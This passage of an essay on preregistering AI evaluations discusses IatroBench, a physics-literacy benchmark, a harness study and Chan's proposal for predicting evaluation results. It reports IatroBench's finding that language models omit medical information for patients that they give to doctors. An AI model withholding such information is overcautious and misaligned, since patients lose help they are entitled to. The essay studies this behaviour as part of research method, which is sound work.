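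A test of the next model also can't answer a question about one particular model, such as whether a developer can safely release it, because the test comes too late and examines the wrong system. For such questions, the researcher needs new test items instead of a new model, ideally written by someone else after the registration. For the lie detector, the next release may also be a closed model whose activations outsiders can't read. The plan would have to specify the next open model and a rule for choosing the layer, such as taking one just past the middle.

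### Registered studies in 2026

Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, tested whether language models withhold from patients medical information that they give to doctors. The main run collected 3,600 responses from six models to 60 scenarios. Gringras registered eight hypotheses before that run, and an appendix compares each registered test with the one he carried out, showing some large differences. In the "structured evaluation" below, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses using a detailed procedure.

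| Registered plan | What Gringras did |
| --- | --- |
| Leave out data from the pilots | Took 540 of the 785 structured-evaluation scores from a pilot |
| Apply the structured evaluation to every response in the main run | Applied it to 245 of the 3,600 |
| Use no system prompt | Told the models to be a helpful assistant |
| Test for omissions using scenario averages, without empty replies | Used individual responses and gave empty replies the worst score |
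| Check the structured evaluation against physicians' scores | Did not run this check |

All six models showed significant omissions under the changed omission test, but only five did under the registered version. For the main finding, Gringras added a test that pools five models. In that test, the gap between answers to patients and to doctors was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 4. The registered tests, which analyzed each model separately, found a significant gap in three of the five. When a different model graded the answers, the pooled gap was 0.22.

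A reader who saw only "Pre-Registered" in the title would think the evidence is firmer than it is. The table lets readers judge for themselves, which they could not do with an unregistered study. Gringras had predicted that the gap would grow with the amount of safety training, and he also reports that it did not. The correlation was 0.10, though five models are too few to rule out a relationship. An author without a public prediction could easily have left that result out.

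In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) used software to keep the evaluation plan from changing. Three models had to work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds from everyday descriptions, including one world where force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration and another where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. Language models judged the answers against written criteria. A researcher could easily loosen such criteria after seeing disappointing results.

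Before the main runs, Zhang put the predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts for each world into one file. The file's header contains a hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a single character. Automatic checks recompute the hash whenever someone saves a new version of the project. If Zhang finds a flaw in the criteria, the old file stays in place, and a new version gets its own label and hash. The test program stops if the provider returns a different model version from the one in the plan.

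These locks prevent undisclosed edits, but they don't show how many private runs came before the file was created. An author who controls a project's records could also rewrite the project's history before publishing it, so a copy held by an outside registry is stronger evidence of the file's date.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, froze the plans for four studies of harnesses before running any model on the replication and test data. In the fourth study, they failed to save certain hashes before the first replication run, so they present all of that study's results as descriptive. They call confirmation on the next model a stronger standard than their own, because freezing the rules doesn't prevent tuning to a particular model.

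The usefulness of a preregistration depends on what researchers do when they depart from it. In Lu and colleagues' study of model rankings, readers learn more from the label "exploratory" than from the existence of a much-amended plan.

Registration also doesn't reveal a faulty experiment. Xu and Chen started with a harness that seemed to improve a small model, and the gain appeared again on fresh data. An audit then found that the harness had been sending the model the correct answers. A researcher could have registered that experiment and followed the plan exactly without discovering the error. When Xu and Chen inserted known defects into their own evaluations, replication with the same software reproduced the distorted result in 9 of 20 cases.

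### Objections

The economist John Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration is worth the trouble for experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. They think it works elsewhere because experiments are expensive to repeat. Vaccaro replies that cheap repetition makes registration more necessary, and points out that researchers now routinely register reviews of existing studies, which they can also redo at almost no cost. Both sides are partly right, because cheap runs create the need for a commitment but also make an ordinary registration easy to get around. The objection is much weaker when the plan depends on a locked test set or an unreleased model.

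Registration also takes time, which several students in the trial complained about. Vaccaro accepts that it may commit researchers to analyses they later recognise as poor. The burden is smaller for a standard benchmark, but Hofman and colleagues expect registration to help most when researchers define their own problem and can't easily get new data.

Another worry is that plans discourage exploration. One of the students, who was enthusiastic about the protocol, realised that he could not have used it for his earlier work on the internal behaviour of language models, but then saw that this work had been exploratory and did not need a registration. Vaccaro likewise says that researchers can explore freely, label the results as exploratory, and register a follow-up study of anything surprising. For the lie detector, the sweep over layers would be exploration, and only the final test would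 need a plan.

A single registered configuration can also be arbitrary. If a researcher registers one prompt out of a hundred reasonable ones, the result is free of selection but may not hold for the other 99. Vaccaro suggests registering a whole set of prompts and models, together with the rule for combining their results. Publishing the code doesn't replace registration, because others can rerun the final configuration but can't see which ones the researcher dropped.

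Some doubts are specific to AI safety. An undated forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, considers a registry linked to a journal that would publish results whether or not a method worked. This could save others from repeating failed experiments. But readers learn little from a failed attempt unless they trust the people who made it, so competent reviewers would have to spend time on the entries. Much safety work is also private. A public registry could draw attention to dangerous research, and if its managers left such work out, a novice might learn from the gaps where to look. The post concludes that the drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits, and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead.

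These are good reasons not to build a comprehensive public registry, but weaker reasons not to register individual evaluations. A developer who tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons could publish only a hash of the plan and give the text to a regulator. The regulator could later confirm that the plan had not changed, without revealing its contents to outsiders. The developer could still do private trial runs before registering the plan, so the regulator would also need to withhold some of the test tasks.

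### Predicting the results of an evaluation

Besides preregistering how they will analyse a result, developers can commit in advance to a prediction of the result itself. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan proposes this as a test of how well people understand a model. They see the results of an initial set of evaluations and then predict, without running the model, how it will do on a different set.

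In Chan's example, a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a model. The regulator builds new tests of the same kind as the developer's own, perhaps with more varied inputs, and describes them in detail. The developer, under supervision and unable to run the tests on the model, predicts whether the model will pass each one. If the predictions are little better than chance, the developer's evaluations are a poor guide to the model's behaviour in new situations. The regulator might then ask for more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

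Such a test could also expose hidden tuning. If a developer picked the best of 40 prompts on 20 tasks and used the winning score as the prediction for new tasks, the prediction would be too high. The size of the error would roughly measure how much the selection had inflated the score, and the regulator would not need to know how many prompts the developer had tried.

The accuracy of developers' predictions should be judged against a baseline, because if a model passes 90% of the tests, a developer who always predicts a pass will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan suggests comparing developers' predictions with those of outsiders who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. If regulators punish only underestimates of a dangerous ability, developers will learn to overestimate it, so Chan suggests that regulators also assess the reasoning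 behind each prediction.

Chan is unsure whether the exercise is worth the effort. A developer who doubts that the first results will generalise could simply run more evaluations. People may also be uniformly bad at such predictions, and then the scores would not distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Developers could easily find out by having their own evaluation teams write down a forecast before each new test.
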